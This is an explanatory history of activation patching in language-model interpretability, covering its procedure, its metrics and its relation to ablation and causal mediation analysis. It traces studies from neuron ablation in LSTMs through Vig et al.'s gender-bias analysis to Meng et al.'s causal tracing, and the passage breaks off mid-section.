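# The history of activation patching as a method in interpretability research

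## What activation patching does

Activation patching is an experimental method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, overwrites the matching activations with the saved ones, and measures any change in the output. If the output changes, the overwritten part carries information that the output depends on.

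Activation patching belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms people can understand. The method took shape between 2020 and 2022, mostly on language models. It is appealing because it tests whether activations causally affect a network's output. Probing, an older technique, trains a small classifier to predict some property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property but, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, does not guarantee that the information affects the network's behaviour. Patching alters the activation itself, so a change in the output is evidence that the network uses that activation, at least on the inputs tested.

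### The parts of a transformer

The language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019), and predicts the next token. A look-up table first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. The model then keeps one running vector for each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

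Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention heads come first, and they move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, forms a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at the given position. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers say feed-forward network) then works on each position separately and adds its own output. Leaving out a rescaling step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as two additions, where x is the stream at one position and the sum runs over the heads in the layer:

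x′ = x + Σ head(x at this and earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the heads and MLP layers, again up to rescaling. This is one reason researchers often measure effects in logits rather than probabilities.

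Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes how the parts might work together on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Early layers combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" and look up the location, and the stream at the "Tower" position then holds something like "located in Paris". The model makes its prediction at the position of "in", so an attention head copies the information there, and the final matrix converts it into a high logit for "Paris". Patching can test this hypothesis about where information sits at each depth.

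### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the standard procedure in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The procedure uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, an altered version on which that behaviour disappears or changes. In their example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

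In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations of the components of interest. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the Colosseum prompt and records the output. The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation, such as the output of a middle MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name, with the value saved from the clean run. Everything earlier in the network stays as it was in the corrupted run, and everything later is recomputed using the altered residual stream. If the model now answers "Paris", the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum.

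A single patch gives little information, so researchers repeat the third run for every component of the same type and plot the results. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve attention heads, so a sweep over its heads takes 144 patched runs. To locate anything, a patch must also replace less than the full residual stream at a layer. Replacing the stream at every position after a given layer always restores the clean output exactly, because later layers then receive nothing from the corrupted prompt.

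To put a number on the result, researchers often use the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda divide the change that the patch makes by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

In a hypothetical example, "Paris" scores 15 and "Rome" 11 in the clean run, a logit difference of 4. In the corrupted run "Paris" scores 10 and "Rome" 12, a difference of −2. After the patch they score 12.5 and 11.5, a difference of 1. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so this one patch closes half the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. The patch also changes the model's top answer from "Rome" to "Paris", but recording only that change would not show that half the gap remains.

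An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing and an effect of 1 means full restoration, but effects can also fall outside this range. With the same invented runs, a patched difference of −3.2 gives an effect of −0.2, and a difference of 4.6 gives 1.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such values as legitimate results and as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. Because of these interactions, the effects of separate patches need not add up to 1.

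### Ablation and patching

Patching developed alongside a simpler technique, ablation, which removes a component's contribution and checks how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching can target specific information in a model's activations, whereas zeroing a component removes everything it carries. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect many facts, including that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. If zeroing a component lowers performance, the loss of any of these could be the cause. Patching changes only the information that differs between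 two prompts chosen by the experimenter. Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but not the language or sentence type, while those from an Italian version of the original prompt change the language but not the landmark. To isolate the parts of the model that determine which attribute of the landmark it retrieves, the experimenter can keep the Colosseum in both prompts and end one with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of".

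Because of this selectivity, patching misses components that behave the same way on both prompts. For example, if one prompt is about Angela Merkel as leader of Germany and the other is about Joe Biden as leader of America, patching can find components that respond to the difference between the two people, but not a component that detects that the sentence concerns a political leader or that the answer should be a country. A null result therefore means only that a component does not respond to this particular change.

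Activation patching differs most from zero ablation and less from mean and resample ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) observe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs and preserve what is constant. Both methods also keep activations nearer to their usual range, whereas zero has no special meaning for most components and can push the model into states it never normally enters.

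Mean and resample ablation can still give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different insertions. For example, suppose an activation is −1 on half the inputs and +1 on the other half, and the next step squares it. Mean ablation inserts 0, so the next step yields 0, which never happens on a real input. Resample ablation inserts −1 or +1, so the next step always yields 1.

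Patching can be done in two directions, called denoising and noising. The Eiffel Tower experiment above is an example of denoising, which puts clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt to find which ones restore the behaviour. Noising would put Colosseum activations into a run on the Eiffel Tower prompt to find which ones break the answer "Paris". Resample ablation is equivalent to noising when the replacement activations come from the corrupted prompt.

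| Operation | Run it alters | Value it writes in | What the researcher looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Corrupted prompt | Activation from the clean prompt | What restores the behaviour |
| Noising | Clean prompt | Activation from the corrupted prompt | What breaks the behaviour |
| Zero ablation | Clean prompt | Zeros | What breaks the behaviour |
| Mean ablation | Clean prompt | Average over a dataset | What breaks the behaviour |
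| Resample ablation | Clean prompt | Activation from another input | What breaks the behaviour |

Heimersheim and Nanda interpret a denoising result as evidence that the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a noising result as evidence that they are necessary to maintain it. Denoising and noising are not symmetric, because the rest of the model is in a different state in each.

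### The choices in every experiment

Activation patching leaves many choices to the researcher. The first is the corrupted prompt, which determines what the experiment tests; *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that it "essentially defines the task". Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", so that the positions in the two prompts line up. The main alternative, Gaussian noising, keeps the original prompt and adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, so the researcher doesn't have to find a matching prompt. But noise doesn't supply an alternative answer such as "Rome", so a researcher who wants a logit difference has to get a wrong answer from elsewhere.

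The researcher next chooses which components to patch. A patch can cover one or more of the following: the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of an attention head or an MLP layer, or a single neuron inside an MLP layer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces and then moving to smaller ones. The most fine-grained experiments use path patching, which changes what one component sends to chosen receivers and leaves its other connections unchanged. The researcher must also choose between noising and denoising.

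Researchers also measure a patch's effect with metrics other than the logit difference, including the probability of the correct answer, accuracy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from the clean run's. Each metric can miss some effects. In the invented example, a patch that damaged the model so badly that every token got the same logit would bring the logit difference to 0, which the formula would convert to a third of the behaviour restored. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference overall, but recommend checking the separate logits for this reason.

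Finally, the researcher must decide how many prompts to use and how varied to make them. Zhang and Nanda averaged results across 500 prompts in one experiment and built 145 pairs of prompts for factual recall in another. Whatever the number, the result is established only for the type of prompt tested, and a component that looks specialised on those prompts may do something else on other text.

Researchers have answered these questions differently. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven well-known papers on six features, including the type of component, the replacement value and the direction, and no two papers matched on all six. The audits of 2023 and 2024 found that changing these choices could change the conclusions.

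### Names for the method

Researchers have not settled on one name for activation patching or one way of doing it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) lists three other names and traces each to a paper: causal mediation analysis to Vig and colleagues in 2020, interchange intervention to Geiger and colleagues, also in 2020, and causal tracing to Meng and colleagues in 2022. Researchers often use these terms as synonyms, though they differ in scope.

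Causal mediation analysis is the broadest and oldest framework for describing activation patching. *AtP* (2024) traces it to work on causal inference by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001, well before anyone applied it to language models. Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a change in input into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen intermediate variable, and a direct effect, which does not. Patching is a way to measure the indirect effect inside a network.

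"Interchange intervention" is the closest term to activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* proposes treating it and "activation patch" as synonyms. "Resample ablation", a term from Chan and colleagues in 2022, usually means noising, although Miller and colleagues use it for patching in general. "Causal tracing" is the most confusing term, because Meng and colleagues gave the name to one specific procedure, denoising with Gaussian noising, and later writers used it for any kind of denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend dropping the term, though keeping it for the original procedure would also avoid the ambiguity.

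"Activation patching" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, uses the term for replacing activations with any other values, including zeros, averages or noise, while Heimersheim and Nanda focus on values copied from a run on a different input. The term's use is still changing. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) applies it to four steering methods, which adjust a model's activations along chosen directions to make it refuse harmful requests.

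## From neuron ablation to causal mediation analysis, 2018 to 2021

By 2018, researchers were using probing classifiers to look for grammatical information inside language models, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but a probe alone could not show whether the model used that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a simple constructed network in which a probe finds information that has no influence on the output. The classifier may also learn the task itself instead of reading off something the model has learned. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same classifier on random labels as a control. A probe that does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones is more trustworthy, but it still doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

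To find out how activations affect a model's output, researchers had to alter them and observe the result. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used gradients from a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states, which improved its subject-verb agreement. Other early experiments used a cruder method, deleting parts of the network.

### Deleting units and heads

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched for the units that track grammatical number in an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. Their model, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, had two hidden layers of 650 units each.

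In a sentence such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", the subject is plural but the noun just before the verb is singular, so a model that copies that noun's number will choose "greets". The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of structure and number, and counted how often the model preferred the correct verb form. They then repeated the test with one unit at a time fixed at zero. Two units, 776 and 988, had exceptional effects. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, and a dash stands for a fall of less than 10%.

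| Sentence | Intact model | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet… | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets… | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boy greets… | 100 | – | – |

On the harder sentences, removing one unit out of 1,300 brought the model's accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular. Showing this contrast required carefully constructed sentences. On a test set of natural sentences, zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so an experimenter with only natural text might have missed unit 988's role.

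On the easiest sentences, where the verb follows the subject directly or after an adverb or two, deleting any single unit did little harm. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that the network also stored number elsewhere, so they trained a linear classifier on all its activity except that of the two units. The classifier could still recover the subject's number for several words. After a second noun of the opposite number, however, its answers became systematically wrong, which suggests that these other units track the latest noun. The network had a short-range backup that was good enough for easy sentences. The deletions alone could not have revealed this backup, because they showed only that the network could do without any one unit on those sentences.

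Redundancy was even more striking in transformers. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each attention head's output by 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it. In an English-to-French translation model, they removed the 96 attention heads of the encoder, the part that reads the English, one at a time and measured the change in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human reference. Only 8 of the removals changed the score significantly, and 4 of those improved it.

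They then kept one head in a layer and switched off the rest. Most layers still worked, but doing this to the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder lowered the translation model's score of about 36 BLEU points by at least 13.5. When they removed heads cumulatively from the whole network, they could take out about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and about 40% in BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, before performance suffered noticeably. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. Because most heads could be removed individually but not all together, they call a head whose removal does little harm "redundant given the rest of the model".

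The order of removal also mattered. Michel and colleagues tried ranking heads by the damage that each deletion had done on its own. They also tried a cheaper score, the average size of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the switch ξ of head h:

importance of h = average of |∂loss / ∂ξ|

This score estimates how sensitive the model is to a small change in the switch, and it can be computed for every head at once with one forward and one backward pass. Pruning by the gradient score worked better than pruning by the exact effect of deleting each head alone, so that effect was a poor guide to what happens when many heads are deleted together.

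Deleting part of a model also reveals little about what that part contributes, since it removes everything the part carries. Lakretz and colleagues could tie their two units to number because they compared singular with plural subjects and then examined how the units behaved over the course of a sentence. A more direct test of the claim that unit 776 stores a plural subject would replace the unit's value with the one it takes on a singular sentence, and check whether the model switches to a singular verb. This would test a prediction about the new output rather than only whether performance gets worse.

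### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

A separate line of research guessed the algorithm a network had learned, then tried to change the network's output in the way that algorithm predicts. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network that turns commands such as "jump opposite left" into a list of actions. The network got 98.47% of its test commands right. Its encoder compresses each command into a single vector of 100 numbers, and its decoder produces the actions from that vector alone.

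Soulos and colleagues trained a second network to approximate the vector as a sum of parts, one for each word in its role in the command. When they gave the decoder the approximation in place of the original vector, it still produced the right actions for 94.83% of commands. In what they call constituent surgery, they then subtracted the part for "opposite" from the vector for "jump opposite left" and added the part for "around". The output changed from two left turns and a jump to an alternating series of left turns and jumps, which is the correct response to "jump around left". The decoder usually produced the expected actions even after several replacements in a row.

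Constituent surgery was close to activation patching, but Soulos and colleagues took the vector they added from their fitted approximation rather than from a run of the original network on a second command. If the approximation had been poor, they could have learned little about the network from a failed surgery. Copying the activation from a second run removes this problem because the new value comes from the network.

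Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, took that step and called it an interchange intervention. They studied the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, and built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. Without the word "not", the entailment runs the other way. A short algorithm solves every pair by storing the relation between the two nouns in a variable and reversing that relation if the sentence contains "not".

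A BERT model trained on an ordinary dataset for this task got only 2.2% of the negated pairs right. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it got 90.0% right on held-out ones with different nouns. The researchers wanted to know whether it now followed the algorithm. They considered 36 vectors where BERT might store the relation between the nouns, one at each of 12 layers for each noun and for a special token that BERT uses for classification. Probes for the relation succeeded on 34 of the 36, so they hardly narrowed the search.

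Each interchange intervention took the vector at one of these places from a run on one example and patched it into a run on another. The algorithm predicts the answer after each swap. If the two examples have the same relation between their nouns, the answer should stay the same, and if the relations differ, it should flip. After trial swaps at all 36 places, the researchers chose the most promising one, the third-layer vector for the noun in the second sentence, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

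BERT did not match the algorithm on the whole dataset, so the researchers searched for subsets of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. They found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸, so the match is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the largest subset covers less than 4% of the examples and contains only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset. Geiger, Richardson and Potts claim only a partial match with the algorithm. They note that their search could have missed larger subsets, and that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs.

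In their 2021 paper, Geiger, Lu and colleagues supplied a theory for these experiments. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect in the algorithm as changing that part has in the network. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes the sum of the first two numbers at some location, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The experimenter overwrites the activation at that location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network did not use the location, the output would still be 6. The abstraction is fully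 established only if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs and a similar test succeeds for the third number.

They applied the method to a much harder set of inference problems with quantifiers, negations and modifiers. A BERT model solved 88.5% of them and an LSTM 46.3%. For each variable in the hypothesised algorithm and each candidate location, they drew 1,000 examples and ran all one million swaps between them. They again looked for the largest subset in which every swap succeeded, but now required at least one successful swap in the subset to change the algorithm's answer. Otherwise, a location that the network ignores could appear to match the algorithm on any set of examples where no swap changes the algorithm's answer.

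BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial subset of examples for almost every variable, while the LSTM's subsets were much smaller. The experiment also compared swaps with probes at the same locations. Probes for one variable, the relation between the two object phrases, succeeded at nearly every location, but swaps identified only a few, the best of them at BERT's fourth layer. This was direct evidence that probing can greatly overstate how widely a model uses a piece of information. The conclusion about the algorithm applies only to the examples in the matching subset.

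*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turned the test into a training method. It trains a network so that activation swaps between a "base" input and a "source" input have the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* later extended the definition to recursive interchange interventions, in which the swapped-in value may itself come from a run where another swap was made.

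### Direct and indirect effects

Interchange interventions test whether a model implements a particular algorithm. Another group of researchers asked more generally how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component, and took their tools from medical statistics. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes how Robins and Greenland approached such a question in 1992. Giving up smoking may reduce the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. To isolate the effect of those other ways, they defined the "pure direct effect" as the change in risk if a person gave up smoking but their blood pressure stayed what it would have been if they had kept smoking.

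Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted this definition under the name "natural direct effect" and defined the indirect effect to match. In his main example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which also affects the disease. Aspirin is the mediator, the variable that carries part of the drug's effect.

One way to remove the influence of aspirin is to give every patient the same fixed dose and then compare treated with untreated patients. Pearl calls the result a controlled direct effect. The natural direct effect instead compares them while each patient takes whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect reverses this: nobody gets the drug, but each patient takes the aspirin they would have taken with it. Write Y(a, b) for the outcome when the patient's treatment is a and their aspirin intake is what it would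 be under treatment b, with 1 for the drug and 0 for no drug. Averaged over patients, the effects are:

total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

natural direct effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

natural indirect effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in general they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing without the drug, the natural indirect effect is zero too. The treatment still cures the patient, but neither effect includes the cure because it comes entirely from the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

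Pearl also explains why an indirect effect has no controlled version. An experimenter can block the path through aspirin by fixing the dose, but the direct path from the drug to the disease has no variable to fix. Natural effects avoid this difficulty, but they require knowing how much aspirin the same patient would take with the drug and without it. A doctor can rarely test a patient twice under identical conditions, so medical researchers need extra assumptions to estimate these effects. This problem doesn't arise with a neural network, because a researcher can run it on the same sentence as often as necessary and set any activation to any value.

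### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models. The input takes the place of the drug, and an attention head or a neuron takes the place of the aspirin. Their subject was gender bias, the tendency of a model to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" rather than "he". They measured it with a ratio:

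y = probability of the anti-stereotypical word / probability of the stereotypical word

A ratio below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. To alter the input, they replaced the profession with a word of the opposite gender from the stereotype, so "nurse" became "man". Write y(a, b) for the ratio when the model reads prompt a while the mediator has the value it takes on prompt b, with u for the original prompt and v for the altered one. For a single prompt, the effects are:

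total effect = y(v, v) / y(u, u) − 1

natural direct effect = y(v, u) / y(u, u) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(u, v) / y(u, u) − 1

Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over many prompts. Pearl had used a simple difference, but they divided by the original ratio because it varies widely between prompts. Activation patching measures the natural indirect effect, here by writing one component's value from a run on "The man said that" into a run on "The nurse said that".

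In the worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6 (93.8 with unrounded ratios). In a hypothetical case, if patching one neuron raised the ratio on the original prompt from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. Both measures depend heavily on the starting ratio. If the ratio for "nurse" had been 0.7, the same final ratio of 13.1 would have given a total effect of only 17.7.

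To test neurons, the study built prompts by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. A "neuron" here is one of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's vector at the profession word's position after a given layer. To test attention heads, the study took prompts from Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the study compares the model's probabilities for the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The altered prompt changes "she" to "he".

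When Vig and colleagues patched a head, they replaced only its attention weights, and the content those weights were applied to still came from the original prompt. Their results for heads therefore cover only the effects of changes in where heads attend, and could miss a head that attends to the same words in both prompts but carries different information from them. The main results also exclude prompts on which changing the pronoun had a negative effect, and the weakest quarter of the rest, so they describe how the model produces bias on prompts where it shows some, rather than how often it does so. For GPT-2 small, these exclusions left 87 of 160 Winobias prompts and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

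#### What the heads and neurons did

A few attention heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small had much larger indirect effects than the others. Vig and colleagues built up a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the joint effect. Patching ten heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. One of the strongest heads attended to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, another to the words just after that candidate, and a third to the other candidate. The effects were not concentrated in this way in a version of the model with random weights, so training produced the pattern.

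Patching ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, but the other 134 may still affect the output. Many heads had negative indirect effects, which partly cancel the positive ones when all 144 are patched. Ten heads chosen for their positive effects can therefore reach the same total.

The heads also appeared to work independently. The summed effects of patching each head alone differed from the effect of patching all heads at once by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. For neurons, the gap was much larger. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all neurons added up to 4.0, while patching them all together gave 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects.

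The choice of scale accounts for at least some of this contrast. The logarithm of the he/she ratio is the logit difference between the two words, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. If each of a thousand neurons independently raised the ratio by 0.5%, their separate effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 147, for a joint effect of about 146. These invented figures are not far from the reported 4.0 and 112.3, yet they involve no interaction between neurons in logits. The total effects in the head experiments were mostly below 1, where the distortion is slight. Two heads that each raised the ratio by 10% would have separate effects adding up to 0.20 and a joint effect of 0.21. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over many prompts, but it shows that a large gap on this scale is weak evidence of synergy.

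The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, both for the strongest heads taken singly and for all heads together. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in a nonlinear model. They showed that the decomposition holds if a no-interaction condition does:

y(v, v) − y(v, u) = y(u, v) − y(u, u)

The left side is the change from restoring a head's original value in a run on the altered prompt, and the right side is the change from writing the altered value into a run on the original prompt. The condition requires a patch to have the same effect in both directions. When Vig and colleagues plotted one side against the other for every head and every Winobias prompt, a straight line with a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0 fitted the points fairly well (R² = 0.78). Researchers were still studying why the effects came so close to adding up in 2026.

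In every version of GPT-2 except the smallest, more of the effect passed through the attention heads than bypassed them. The rest presumably reached the output more directly, for instance because the embedding of "he" makes "was caring" less likely regardless of the earlier words.

Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis with three other measures of bias and five other models. The choice of measure made little difference to which heads and layers stood out, although the effects looked less sparse in absolute terms. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which like GPT-2 can predict text from left to right, gave similar results for heads. BERT and two related models did not do so consistently. These models fill in missing words, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, and the team tried six. In the large version of BERT, the effects appeared sparse under one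 scoring method and spread out under another, which showed as early as 2020 that the apparent location of a behaviour could depend on how it was measured.

### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied mediation analysis to syntactic agreement, which Lakretz and colleagues had studied by deletion. Three of the six authors had also worked on the gender-bias study. The team kept that study's definitions but changed the behaviour, the altered input and the comparisons.

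Their altered input swaps the number of the subject, for instance "author" for "authors". Unlike with Gaussian noising, both prompts are ordinary sentences, and each has a correct verb form. The swap also simplifies the arithmetic. If y is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, then swapping the subject makes the wrong form right, and the total effect depends only on how well the model does on the two ordinary prompts:

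total effect = 1 / [y(singular subject) × y(plural subject)] − 1

If the model favoured the right verb by 40 to 1 in both cases, y would be 0.025 each time and the total effect would be 1,599. Grammar constrains a verb much more tightly than a stereotype constrains a pronoun, and Finlayson and colleagues found average effects between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly follows the subject, compared with less than 250 in the gender-bias study.

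The total effect combines both directions of the swap, so it does not show differences between singular and plural. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also reported the grammaticality margin, the probability of the right form divided by that of the wrong one, separately for singular and plural subjects. In GPT-2 Medium, the margin was larger for plural subjects in every sentence structure, a bias similar to the one Lakretz and colleagues had found in the LSTM. Unlike accuracy, the margin also measures how much more probability a model gives to the right form. Larger models get agreement right more often, but they did not consistently have larger total effects.

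To locate the mechanism, the team measured the indirect effect of each neuron on 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, then averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. GPT-2 showed two patterns. When the verb directly follows the subject, the effects rise steadily toward the last layers. When anything comes between them, even a single adverb, the effects peak at the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero at the end. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, and XLNet showed only the second. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the patterns as evidence of two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for longer distances, consistent with the short-range and long-range units in the LSTM.

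Part of this difference may come from the position of the patch. The gender-bias study patched neurons at the word that differs between the prompts. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, then when the verb directly follows the subject, they were patching the position where GPT-2 predicts the verb, and a change in the last layer there affects the output directly. When an adverb separates the subject from the verb, GPT-2 predicts the verb at a later position. A change at the subject's position after the last layer cannot reach that later position, so the effect must fall to zero whatever mechanism the model uses. The rise toward the last layers in one case and the fall to zero in the other would then be poor evidence for two mechanisms, though the peak in the upper-middle layers would still need an explanation.

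Finlayson and colleagues also asked whether the same neurons handle agreement in different structures. For each pair of structures, they compared the overlap between the top 5% of neurons with the structures' grammatical similarity, which they measured using features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause. At layer 21 of the 24 in GPT-2 Medium, the pattern of neuron overlap looked much like the pattern of grammatical similarity. This match is suggestive but looks somewhat stronger than it should, because the researchers displayed the layer that fitted best and had increased the weight of distance in their similarity measure after a first version gave results that seemed unlike human judgement.

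The team found the results for attention heads harder to interpret. The number swap produced positive and negative effects about equally often, and for most structures the effects across all heads added up to nearly zero, so the team suspected that they were looking at noise. They returned to ablation, setting each head to zero, and the effects became much more consistent across structures. A head in the first layer was always important, and it always attended to the second word of the prompt. Another early head always attended to the fifth word.

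A head that attends to a fixed position behaves much the same whether the subject is singular or plural, so deleting the head reveals its effect but swapping its activations between the two prompts does not. The paper describes zeroing, more simply called ablation, as a "controlled" indirect effect in Pearl's sense, although Pearl had argued that indirect effects have no controlled version.

Finlayson and colleagues recommended that later work patch groups of neurons and heads together. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), it was still largely unknown in April 2026 how far different grammatical constructions share the same heads, and causal studies of shared mechanisms had mostly stayed at the level of tokens.

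## Causal tracing of factual recall, 2022

The mediation studies of 2020 and 2021 examined stereotypes and grammar. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigated where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Yonatan Belinkov, one of its four authors, had worked on both earlier studies. Its method, causal tracing, kept their notion of an indirect effect but measured it differently.

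Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's name instead of writing a second prompt, and they tracked the probability of the right answer instead of comparing two words. They mapped the effect of restoring activations at every layer and every position in the prompt. When they traced MLP and attention layers separately, they restored ten adjacent layers at a time.

### The procedure

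GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researcher saves every hidden state h(i, l), the residual stream at position i after layer l. The embedding is h(i, 0).

In the corrupted run, the model gets the same prompt, but the researcher adds noise to the embedding of each token in the subject's name:

h(i, 0) becomes h(i, 0) + ε

Each component of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings in a body of ordinary text. The noise hides which landmark the prompt is about but leaves the embeddings of "is in downtown" unchanged.

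In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noisy embeddings but patches in the clean hidden state at one position and layer. If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, the effects are:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Causal tracing is therefore a form of denoising, whereas Vig and colleagues had patched in the opposite direction.

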